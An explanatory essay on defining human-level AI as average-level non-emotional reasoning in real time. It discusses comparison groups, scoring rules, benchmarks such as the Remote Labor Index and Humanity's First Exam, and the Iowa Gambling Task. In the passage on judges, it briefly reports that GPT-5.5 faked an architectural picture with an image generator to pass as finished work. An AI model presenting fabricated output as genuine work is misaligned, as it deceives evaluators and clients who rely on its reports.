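# Defining human-level AI as average human reasoning in real time

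## What the definition says and where it comes from

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people over a broad range of mental work. Researchers have treated it as a goal, and forecasters have treated it as a milestone. The phrase doesn't specify which people, which work or how fast, so two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has reached human level. Many writers call the same thing strong AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though some use AGI for something more or less demanding.

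One definition of human-level AI is a system that does non-emotional reasoning and problem solving at the level of an average person, in real time. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the view of the writer's friend that most people in 1995 would have called present-day AI humanlike, and that people change the standard whenever the technology improves. Writing down a definition before anyone tests a system doesn't prevent such changes, but it lets others notice them.

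### The four parts

A system can miss any one of the definition's four parts while meeting the other three.

The ability being tested is reasoning and problem solving, which means working out what follows from what one knows and finding a way from a problem to a solution. A chess program meets the definition's other conditions, since it plays far better than the average person, moves within the time limit, and chess is not emotional work. But it cannot plan a journey or find the flaw in an argument. A contributor to *Taboo human level intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes good chess programs as superhuman in their own domain and utterly subhuman at everything else. The definition does not specify a broad range of reasoning and problem solving, but it excludes chess programs only if it is read that way.

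The word "non-emotional" excludes emotional skills from the test, so a system can meet the definition without being able to console a friend. It also means that emotional skills alone are not enough. A companion chatbot might recognize a user's distress and find the right words as well as an average person would, at the speed of conversation. That involves some reasoning, at an average level and in real time, but the chatbot would not qualify on that ability alone. One argument for the exclusion comes from a commenter on *Biological anchors*, a post about forecasting AI from the computing power of the brain, who wrote that machines would not need emotional intelligence to build one another and outproduce the world economy. This is a good reason for the exclusion if the concern is economic change, but not if someone wants a machine to work in a hospice.

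The definition requires a system to reason at least at the average human level, so a system that does better than average also passes. A program that reasons as broadly, as well and as promptly as an eight-year-old fails on level alone if the comparison group (the people whose performance sets the human level) consists of adults.

Real time means finishing a task in no more time than a person would take, or before the situation the task concerns has changed. A fully detailed simulation of an ordinary adult's brain that took a month to do an hour of thinking would fail on speed alone, even though its answers would be as good as the adult's. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, warned that an early human-level system might be much slower than a person as well as more expensive. It separated human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at the cost of a human worker.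 The definition here matches neither, because it limits time but not price, so a system that costs a million dollars an hour can qualify if it is fast enough.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

In philosophy, strong AI is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. The American philosopher John Searle attacked this claim in a 1980 paper, "Minds, Brains, and Programs", with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions for handling Chinese characters. By following the instructions, the person answers written questions in a way that a Chinese speaker finds sensible, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding.

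In computer science, strong AI more often means a machine with a certain range of abilities, but both uses appear in the same literature. *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, a set of interviews by the blogger Alexander Kruel, includes a biographical note that describes a book by the independent scientist J. Storrs Hall as being about the "(possibly) imminent development of strong AI", meaning something engineers might soon build. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of notes that experts left on a survey about the future of AI, includes a warning from George Deane against confusing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term, with conscious machines. Deane said that creating strong AI would depend on whether consciousness can arise out of a program. In his usage, a machine could do every job in the economy and still not be strong AI.

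The four-part definition concerns only abilities. With good enough instructions, Searle's room would meet the reasoning and average-level parts, whether or not anything inside it understands a word. Taken literally, the room would fail on speed, because a person looking up rules in books takes far longer to reply than a fluent speaker. If the person had a faster way to look up rules, the room might pass, but this would not change Searle's conclusion.

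### Latency, throughput and slowdown factor

Latency is the time from giving a system one task to getting its result. Throughput is the number of tasks that all running copies together finish per hour. The slowdown factor is the time an AI takes on a task divided by the time a person takes, so a factor of 1 or less is real time.

If an average person needs 30 minutes to compare three insurance policies and pick one, and an AI takes five hours to make an equally good choice, the AI's latency is five hours and its slowdown factor is 300 ÷ 30 = 10. The person completes two such tasks an hour, and the AI completes a fifth of one. If 20 copies of the AI each work on a different customer's policies, throughput rises to four tasks an hour, double the person's rate, but the slowdown factor stays at 10 and every customer still waits five hours. More generally, *n* copies with a slowdown factor of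 *s* get through as much work as *n*/*s* people, as long as the tasks do not depend on one another.

Real time, in the definition, is a condition on latency, which is different from throughput. When Kruel asked Hall how hard it would be to go from AI as good as humans at technical work to AI that is substantially better, Hall gave an answer about throughput. He said to make 20,000 copies and organize them like Google or Apple, and that the difficulty is economic. Even if each copy worked at a tenth of human speed, together they would match the output of 2,000 people, which is still a large firm. But some work can't be divided. William Uther, another researcher in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, considered a machine that learns about people by talking to everyone on Earth at once, and pointed out that certain parts of learning about a system cannot run in parallel. When each step has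 to wait for the result of the one before, extra copies don't help, and the time taken depends on latency.

As an extreme hardware example, Hall also supposed that all the world's computers in 1970 might have been just enough to run one human-equivalent program. If together they ran it at human speed, one of them, with the same program and enough storage, would have run it slower by a factor of roughly the number of computers in the world. The program would be just as capable, but too slow to be useful to anyone who wanted an answer.

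Sometimes the deadline for a task doesn't depend on how fast a person works. A car must brake before it reaches an obstacle, for example, whatever a human driver's reaction time. In his comment for PT-AI, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich cited the control of aircraft and cars as limited tasks on which computers already act at superhuman rates.

### How "human-level" caused trouble in Kruel's interviews

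Disputes over what "human-level" means, and whether speed belongs in the definition, came up throughout the interviews that Kruel published on LessWrong under the name XiXiDu. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the interviews to 2011–2013. Kruel emailed researchers a standard list of questions about AI and its risks, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts who took part. Before he began, he asked LessWrong readers to help refine the questions, according to the revision notes of the site's *Interview series on risks from AI*.

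The first question on the early list was by what years respondents saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". A follow-up question was how likely such an AI was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. For this question, Kruel told respondents to suppose a human-level AI "running at human-level speed" with a very fast internet connection. This wording separates level from speed, so a human-level AI could in principle run at some other speed. The four-part definition also separates them, but it makes speed one of the conditions for being human-level.

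Speed affected the answers. The historian Richard Carrier told Kruel that an AI thinking at human pace could learn no faster than a person, whatever its internet connection. One that fitted ten seconds of thought into each second, a slowdown factor of 0.1, could learn ten times as fast until access to data limited it. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, told Kruel that the chance of massive self-improvement was very near zero for a system with fixed processing power, but 90 percent within five years if the system could copy itself or otherwise gain more processing power. Kruel's remark had specified how fast one AI ran, but not how many AIs there were.

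The complaints were about the other half of the phrase, "human level". Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, called the term rather vague in an interview that TIME dates to 2011, but he still gave Kruel the years he asked for. Demski pointed out that it could mean the level of a child or of an adult, and that a system might need 20 years of training to get from one to the other. Uther asked whether Kruel meant the machine before or after its 20 years of learning. Leo Pape, a postdoctoral researcher with an interest in robotics, assumed that the machine must have a body, and said that a robot soccer team beating professional players would impress him. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, replaced the question with one about the share of human jobs that machines could do.

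More careful wording can deal with all of those. If the question specifies "adult" and "after training", and says whether a body matters, the respondents are at least answering the same question. Pat Hayes, a veteran of AI research, raised an objection that is harder to fix with wording. He declined to give any dates, arguing that intelligence, unlike sea level, has no single scale on which to mark a human height. Machines were already above people in some respects and below them in others. The same argument has come back since the arrival of large language models. *Taboo human level intelligence* describes them as roughly human-level overall, with some strengths and weaknesses outside the human range, and concludes that people should drop the term.

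Hayes's point rules out any definition that needs a single number for intelligence. It is a weaker objection to a definition that sets a minimum standard, because someone can check whether a system does at least as well as an average person on each of a long list of reasoning tasks without adding up the results. But somebody then has to write the list and decide what to conclude if the system meets the standard on nearly all of the tasks.

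It is hard to tell how much the vague phrase harmed the interviews. AI Impacts counted only 20 respondents who gave a full set of years, but some of the others doubted that anyone could forecast human-level AI, however it was defined.

Kruel rewrote the list anyway. The new opening question dropped "human-level" and asked about AI "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. One reader, commenting on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, thought the answers had improved a lot, but this was an impression based mostly on different people answering different questions. Uther's view is better evidence because he answered both the human-level questions and a later set about research. He found "automated science" a much clearer subject for a question than human-level AGI. The new wording could still be misread. Kruel was asking about capabilities, but Pei Wang,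 who builds general-purpose AI systems, took "as good as humans" to mean that the AI would process information by roughly the same principles as people, even if its capabilities were different.

Another reader objected that "roughly as good as humans" suggested a machine that matched people ability by ability, which no one expected. The reader proposed adding "or better, perhaps unevenly", to make human performance a lower bound. Kruel agreed, and the phrase is in the final list on LessWrong. A third commenter saw no need for the addition and suggested avoiding the problem by defining human-level AI as AI that can solve the same problems as a human "within the same time". This commenter said the whole purpose of the adjective "human-level" was to avoid requiring the machine to resemble a brain, so that human-level AI would cover far more systems than humanlike AI.

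That suggestion is the closest in the exchange to the four-part definition. It tests which problems the machine solves and how long it takes, regardless of how it works inside. It does not specify which human to compare with, and it makes no exception for emotional work. Kruel's final list instead confined the work to technical fields and, for the self-improvement question, raised the comparison group to professionals. It also dropped the remark about speed, so respondents still had to estimate the chance of a leap to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years, but without being told how fast the AI was thinking.

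## Deciding what counts as average human level

Testers who compare an AI with the average person have to decide which people to average. The same results can count as a pass or a fail depending on this choice, so testers should make it before they see any results.

### Choosing the people

The widest practical comparison group is all adults, since counting everyone alive would include babies. Hundreds of millions of adults cannot read and would score close to zero on a written reasoning test, even though many of them plan, bargain and diagnose faults well. Including them would lower the average, mostly because of illiteracy rather than poor reasoning. A tester can avoid this problem by reading the questions aloud or by recruiting only adults who can read the language of the test.

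Comparing AI with a narrower group of people usually sets a higher standard. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its own comparison group, the whole range of specialists who sell their work online, with the well-educated individuals in a definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Matching the whole range of specialists is harder than matching any one of them. An architect may be unable to compose music and a composer may be unable to draw a floor plan, but an AI that matched the whole group would have to do both.

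Adults in general are the natural comparison group for a definition that refers to the average person. A tester who uses professionals instead is applying a different standard, though it may be more useful to an employer.

### Mean or median

"Average" can refer to the mean or the median, and the two differ when a few people do much better or much worse than the rest. Suppose five people solve a puzzle in 4, 5, 6, 7 and 38 minutes. The mean is 12 minutes and the median is 6. An AI that takes 10 minutes is slower than four of the five people. Its slowdown factor is 0.83 against the mean, which counts as real time, but 1.67 against the median, which does not. Working times are often skewed like this. The freelance projects that Mazeika and colleagues collected took a mean of 28.9 hours but a median of 11.5, because some very long jobs raised the mean.

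On easy tests, unusual scores are more likely to be at the bottom. If nine people score 100 and one scores 20, the mean is 92 and the median is 100. An AI that scores 95 beats the mean but does worse than nine of the ten people. In both examples the median fits the phrase "average person" better, because it marks the middle of the group, while the mean can be a score that nobody got.

The median can still mislead if the tester takes it question by question. If 70 percent of people answer each of 100 questions correctly, an imaginary person who always gives the majority's answer scores 100, while a real person in the middle of the group scores about 70. The tester should count each person's correct answers first, then find the median of those totals.

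### Training and tools

In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company demonstrating a new AI that cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorize a phone number. The company replies that its AI is human-level, since most people can't do these things either. But many adults would get the right product, 289,421, with pencil and paper, and nearly all would with a calculator. The AI's failure therefore counts against it only if the people it is compared with are allowed such tools.

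In the expert surveys of 2016 and 2022, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) meant that "unaided machines" could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, according to AI Impacts. The definition doesn't specify what help the workers may use. A fairer rule is to give both sides whatever tools a person normally has for the task, except the AI being tested. If people could consult that AI, they could submit its answers whenever those were better than their own, so the AI could never come out ahead.

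Training raises a similar problem. Kruel's respondents wanted to know whether he meant a machine before or after its years of learning, and the same question applies to the people it is compared with. If an AI trained on thousands of spreadsheets outscores someone who has never opened one, the difference reflects experience as well as reasoning. Testers can set tasks that need no special training, or they can find people who have it. A definition that refers to the average person calls for the first option, since the average person has no training in any particular trade.

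### Every ability or the overall score

Suppose a tester has settled all of this and measures five abilities on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| Ability | Average adult | AI | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing conclusions from statements | 70 | 95 | +25 |
| Solving arithmetic word problems | 60 | 98 | +38 |
| Planning a day of errands | 65 | 80 | +15 |
| Finding the cause of a fault | 70 | 85 | +15 |
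| Reading diagrams and maps | 85 | 62 | −23 |
| Mean of the five | 70 | 84 | +14 |

The AI passes on the overall score, with 84 against 70. It fails if it has to match the average adult on every ability, because it is 23 points behind on diagrams and maps.

The overall score depends on how much weight each ability gets. With equal weights the AI scores higher, and it would stay ahead until diagrams and maps made up slightly more than half of the total. A bigger problem is that a strength can make up for a weakness in the overall score but may not in real work. For example, an AI that misreads a map will send a delivery van to the wrong street, however good it is at arithmetic.

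Requiring every ability avoids this problem, but most people would not meet that standard. Half of all people are at or above the median on any one ability, so if the five abilities were unrelated, only one person in 32 would be at or above the median on all five. The real share is higher because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But even if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, the share would be only one in six.

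The bar is even higher for an AI, because its abilities are more uneven. Suppose engineers fix the weakness in the example, so that the AI reaches 85 on diagrams and maps and its other scores stay the same. It now matches the average adult on every ability for the first time, and it is at least 15 points ahead on the other four. AI Impacts makes this argument under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman", quoting a discussion in the Superintelligence Reading Group. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at each mental skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than a person at many of them. According to the discussion, this matters for anyone using forecasts, because the effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before any system technically qualifies.

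The discussion also considers a looser reading, "competitive with a human", which allows a machine to lack some human skills if it has superhuman ones. It rejects this reading because a company may already pay more for a machine than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman by that measure even though it cannot reason. This objection is strong against a standard based on price but weaker against an overall score on a list of reasoning tasks, since a microscope would score zero.

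At the other extreme, AI Impacts think it would be too strict to require AI to replace people in every economically useful skill. If AI could not fully compete for waiters' jobs only because a few customers preferred humans, this would make little difference. They also consider an AI that replaces all hairdressers by offering haircuts that are slightly worse in some respects but far cheaper. If this AI does not count as human-level, machines could replace everyone without human-level AI ever existing.

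A tester can require the AI to reach the average on, say, 80 percent of the listed abilities, a standard between judging only its overall score and requiring the average on every ability. The AI in the example passes, since it leads by at least 15 points on four of the five abilities. If the score for the weakest ability is also reported, readers can judge whether that ability matters for the work in question.

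### Yampolskiy's argument that human-level is not general

So far the tests have contained only tasks that people can do. Yampolskiy argues that this is why human-level AI and AGI differ. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Some machines can learn tasks that no person can, so people are not general, and neither is an AI that only matches them.

The argument depends on such tasks existing. One of Yampolskiy's examples is predicting someone's age, gender and smoking habits from a picture of the retina, which specialized AI could already do in 2020. Another comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who imagined cutting the optic nerve and reconnecting its million or so fibers in a random but fixed order. He thought the brain would never learn to see as well through the scrambled connection, even if this happened in infancy. To show that a task is out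 of reach, Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast an average person learns it and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

The conclusion follows from Yampolskiy's definition, and the retina example alone makes it plausible. But many people use the term AGI to mean something closer to human breadth, and his argument gives them no reason to stop. He also argues that if AGI can learn everything learnable, it is already superintelligent, so the debate over how fast AI would go from AGI to superintelligence is settled "from definitions" in favor of a sudden jump. The choice of a word can't settle that debate, because engineers might still spend decades getting from a machine that matches people to one that can learn everything, whatever they call the machines in between.

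The argument is useful for the four-part definition because it limits the task list. An AI can be human-level without reading retinal images, and it can fail at mental multiplication, as the average person does.

The task list matters even more for an overall score. Yampolskiy suggests that the AI of 2020 was already smarter than any individual if performance is averaged across all possible problems, because one system could in theory combine separate programs for translation, games and everything else. He calls this conclusion somewhat controversial. An average over all possible problems includes vast numbers of problems nobody will ever need to solve, and an AI could outperform people on those while failing at most of what people do in a day.

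### Whether "human" names a fixed group

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the more basic objection that "human-level intelligence" does not define anything, because it has no definite reference point. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks, agreed way of combining abilities or fixed allowance of resources. Majumdar adds that even an agreed human baseline would not measure generality, because people do well on tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and badly on others, such as large-scale arithmetic. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition of AGI.

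A tester can reply by stating what the phrase leaves out: the comparison group, the tasks and how often each one comes up, the scoring rule, and the limits on time and tools. Whether an AI reaches the level is then an ordinary factual question. Majumdar's own approach supports this reply, since the paper treats any claim of AGI as incomplete until it specifies a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a measure of performance and a resource budget.

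The human standard can be written in the same notation. Let Π(τ, A; B) be the score of an AI, A, on a task τ with a budget B, and let Π(τ, H; B) be the score of the comparison group, H. The AI passes overall if E[Π(τ, A; B)] ≥ E[Π(τ, H; B)], where E is the average over tasks drawn from the agreed list. It passes on every task if Π(τ, A; B) ≥ Π(τ, H; B) for each τ. Both conditions are comparisons with people, as Majumdar says, but the four-part definition requires nothing more.

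Even with this reply, another of Majumdar's results still holds. An AI may satisfy a definition of AGI for one mix of tasks and fail it after an arbitrarily small change in the mix, if the change adds tasks on which its performance collapses. How much this matters depends on the scoring. On a scale of 0 to 100, replacing 1 percent of the tasks can change an average by at most one point, so the AI in the example would keep most of its 14-point lead. If an AI has to pass every task, however, a single new task can make it fail.

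DeepMind's DeepQ network is an example of such a collapse. DeepMind had reported that it played the computer game Breakout at a human level. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that even a change in screen brightness badly damaged its play, though it would make no difference to a person. He wants to reserve "human-level" for benchmarks that require learning from few examples, coping with data unlike the training data and handling new tasks. The first requirement goes beyond the four-part definition, which covers what a system can do, not how much practice it needed. But the other two are reasonable checks on whether an AI has an ability or only shows it under the exact conditions of the test.

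### AI against ordinary people

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test around small changes of this kind. It has 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each initial question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

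The researchers then tested 18 models. On a single try, the five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly, and do so consistently over repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Yet each of the five could solve every family at least some of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

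The drop matters most when an AI works through many steps without supervision. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with a small error rate on each step can still fail most long tasks. If each step has an independent 97 percent chance of success and no errors are caught, a 23-step task will fail slightly more often than it succeeds.

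People are also inconsistent, so it would be unfair to compare an AI's score for consistent success with a person's score on a single try. Someone who slips on one easy question in 50 gets four in a row right only 92 percent of the time. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), participants answered the same everyday reasoning questions twice, and their accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, which the study calls moderately consistent. People who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, so carelessness and guessing could not explain all their errors.

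Assuming that ordinary people get easy questions right is also risky. For *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), researchers gave volunteers questions they had also put to AI models, and expected the volunteers to get around 90 percent right. A significant portion had trouble with mathematical word problems and symbolic reasoning, and people also fell for some of the trick questions. Many of their wrong answers were the same as the models' or very similar. The volunteers' median age was 23, so they were not a representative sample of all adults. *BrainBench* (2026) acknowledges that it has no formal human baseline for its 100 commonsense questions, which are meant to be trivially easy for people.

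Kelly and colleagues describe their tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete. This has the same problem as taking the median question by question, because a majority can get each question right while the median person still gets several wrong. The five best models already pass on the overall score if the average adult gets 95 percent of the 544 questions right on a single try, but they narrowly fail if the average adult gets 99 percent. The researchers picked questions that models had found difficult, so the same models would probably do better on an ordinary selection of easy questions.

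On a test of every ability, models are weakest at vision. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of their wrong answers. According to Rojas, the main kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, which accounted for 31 percent, and miscounting objects, which accounted for 23 percent. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A tester who counts reading a picture as part of reasoning could therefore fail a model that would pass on text alone.

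### AI against professionals

The Remote Labor Index compares AI with people who are paid for the work. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. The 358 freelancers they recruited had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform. Each project includes the client's brief, any necessary files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score, or automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI succeeds. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, and the projects exclude physical work and work that requires dealing directly with clients, such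 as tutoring.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had set a record of 15.8 percent in tests described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported scores of 41.3 percent for the new model and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

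Fable 5.2 is probably still below the level of the average professional, but it is much closer than its score of 41.3 percent suggests. The professional's score is 100 percent only because the professional's own work is the standard. If a second, equally good freelancer did all the projects, evaluators would sometimes prefer the original. Because the score counts work judged at least as good as the original, the second freelancer would score 50 percent plus half the percentage of ties, or 62.5 percent if a quarter of the comparisons were ties. An AI that matched the average professional should therefore score between 50 and 100 percent, or possibly less if the freelancers had submitted their best work.

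The average adult has no training in computer-aided design or animation and could complete few of these projects, even with the right software, so Fable 5.2 is almost certainly well above the average person on this work. The same score can count as superhuman when compared with untrained adults and below human level when compared with professionals.

Averaging over projects also hides how uneven the results are. The Center for AI Safety found that models did not do worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled professional does quickly. The models had more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one.

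The choice of judge can also change the result. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, GPT-5.5's score rose from 6.25 percent to 17.9 percent. GPT-5.5 had faked one architectural picture with an image generator, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model the picture supposedly came from.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, compared models with a narrower group, its own staff. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met Epoch's standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good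 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An employer's standard differs from an average, though, because it describes the work that a manager expects, and an average employee may fall short of it on some days and exceed it on others.

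## Deciding what "non-emotional" leaves out

After choosing the comparison group and the scoring rule, a tester must still decide which tasks "non-emotional" excludes. The word could refer to what an AI feels, what it can do for people, or how it makes decisions.

### Three readings of the word

On one reading, the AI does not have to feel anything. This reading removes no tests and almost no jobs from the definition, because graders score answers and employers pay for results. An AI that picks the right insurance policy has done the task whether or not it was pleased. The exceptions are jobs in which the feeling is part of what the customer wants, such as being a paid companion who really enjoys the visits. On this reading, the definition doesn't require consciousness, and a system could be human-level without being strong AI in Searle's sense.

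On another reading, the AI does not have to understand or handle other people's emotions. This excuses it from consoling a friend, but also from tests that ask what someone is feeling or how to calm an angry colleague. It also rules out many tests of social judgment, an area in which language models can outperform people (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*). Almost all of counseling is excluded, as are parts of nursing, teaching and customer service. In nursing, for example, working out a dose still counts, but reassuring a frightened patient does not.

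"Non-emotional" could also mean that the AI's own decisions need not depend on anything like emotion. A person may turn down an investment because it feels wrong, while an AI may reach the same decision by calculation. If the word only allows the AI to work without emotion, the definition still covers every job and test. But some people might read it as banning emotion from the AI's reasoning, and they would have to examine a system's internal workings before judging it human-level. Others might exclude every task that people do with the help of emotion, which could rule out a lot of everyday decision-making if a well-known theory in neuroscience is right.

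### Whether people can reason without emotion

The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain the behavior of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the middle. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (1996), he reports that these patients had normal IQ, language and memory, and could solve logical problems in the clinic. Yet they struggled to plan a working day or choose suitable friends, and they lost money and social standing because of their decisions. They also showed and felt less emotion than their situations would normally produce. Damasio inferred that the loss of emotion contributed to the bad decisions.

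Damasio proposed that the brain stores a link between a type of situation and the bodily state that accompanied it in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the link brings back that state, either in the body or only in the brain's representation of the body. The state marks an option as good or bad, sometimes without the person noticing. The person can then reject some options immediately and reason about the few left. Without these markers, people have to compare every option by logic, which he says is slower and may leave out past experience. If he is right, emotion helps people reason in real time.

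To measure the patients' problem in a laboratory, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, introduced a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. The player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over one card at a time from any of four decks. Every card pays a reward, and some also carry a penalty that the player can't predict. The experimenter tells the player to make as much profit as possible and to switch decks at will, but doesn't reveal that the game ends after 100 cards. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the payoffs for the first ten cards of each deck:

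| Deck | Reward per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player's score is the number of cards taken from C and D minus the number taken from A and B. The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, often went back to A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. The patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group, so brain damage in general did not explain the result. One patient, E.V.R., took the test four times over several months and did not improve, whereas healthy players got better with practice.

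In a follow-up, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), the same team also recorded skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, and interrupted the game to ask players what they knew. Before healthy players could say which decks were good, they had begun to favor those decks and to show a skin response ahead of risky choices. The patients never developed this response, and some continued to choose the bad decks even after working out which ones they were. The team concluded that unconscious signals guide healthy people before conscious knowledge does.

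Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had volunteered. The earlier questions were very open, asking players to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, name the one they would keep if they could have only one, and estimate its rewards and penalties. From these estimates they calculated what the student should expect to win or lose per card:

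expected result = reward − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty

For deck A, a student with accurate estimates would get 100 − (5 ÷ 10) × 250 = −$25. Anyone who can report these figures knows enough to avoid the deck. Because decks A and B are ahead early in the game, Maia and McClelland counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid best so far. Students who chose well could nearly always report knowledge that justified the choice. Most already showed such knowledge when the questions began, after 20 cards. In the 1997 experiment, players did not have even a hunch until about the 50th card on average.

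This means that unconscious markers aren't needed to explain how healthy people play, although Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled them out. They favored the explanation that the patients have trouble abandoning a habit that has been paying off, as players must with Deck B, which pays $100 a card until the ninth card brings the $1,250 penalty. They cite an experiment by Fellows and Farah, who rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients then did about as well as healthy players.

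In response, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, argued that the hypothesis is about emotional signals, whether conscious or not, and makes no claim about how much players know. It predicts that patients can recognize the bad decks and still choose them. They added that abandoning a habit requires a stop signal, which they consider emotional. But if any signal that ends a losing habit counts as emotional, the results from the rearranged decks can hardly be evidence against the hypothesis.

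The game is also less precise than either side assumed. When Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed Maia and McClelland's data, they found that healthy players who answered the original questions took 27 of their 100 cards from deck B and only 14 from deck A, though the two decks lose equally in the long run. Players seem to like frequent wins. Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025) report in *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* that results from brain-injured patients conflict on whether the location of the damage matters, and that earlier samples ranged from only 6 to 29 people. The patients do show that someone can score normally on reasoning tests and still make terrible decisions, but the evidence that missing emotion is the cause is weaker.

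Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine may not need emotion to make the same decisions. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the Iowa task to 120 people and five language models. They changed the wording and the payoffs so that the models could not rely on descriptions of the original game. All five models outscored the people, and they generally learned faster and stuck more consistently to the decks with the best record. One possible reason is that a language model with a written record of every card can calculate the net result of each deck. Bechara's team found that even players with superior memory and IQ could not calculate it exactly, so people have to rely on an overall impression.

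A tester should therefore keep tasks in which emotion may help people. The definition covers only how good a decision is and how long it takes, so Damasio's theory of how people reach decisions doesn't rule these tasks out. Removing them all would also exclude ordinary reasoning, such as planning a day of errands.

### How models do on tests of emotional understanding

Language models do well on written tests of emotional skills, which a "non-emotional" definition would exclude. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests designed for people. One question asks what Alfonso is most likely to feel when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace: joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Another asks what to do when a colleague who is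 losing his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker's next meeting, with options ranging from canceling the meeting to offering to talk another day. The models averaged 81 percent, while people had averaged 56 percent in the studies that originally validated the tests. Many of those people were students, so they don't represent adults in general.

The meaning of a correct answer depends on how it was chosen. For one of the tests, experts chose the best responses. For others, the answers came from psychological theories, such as a theory of which approach to conflict suits which circumstances. A person who would succeed in comforting the crying colleague some other way could still lose the mark.

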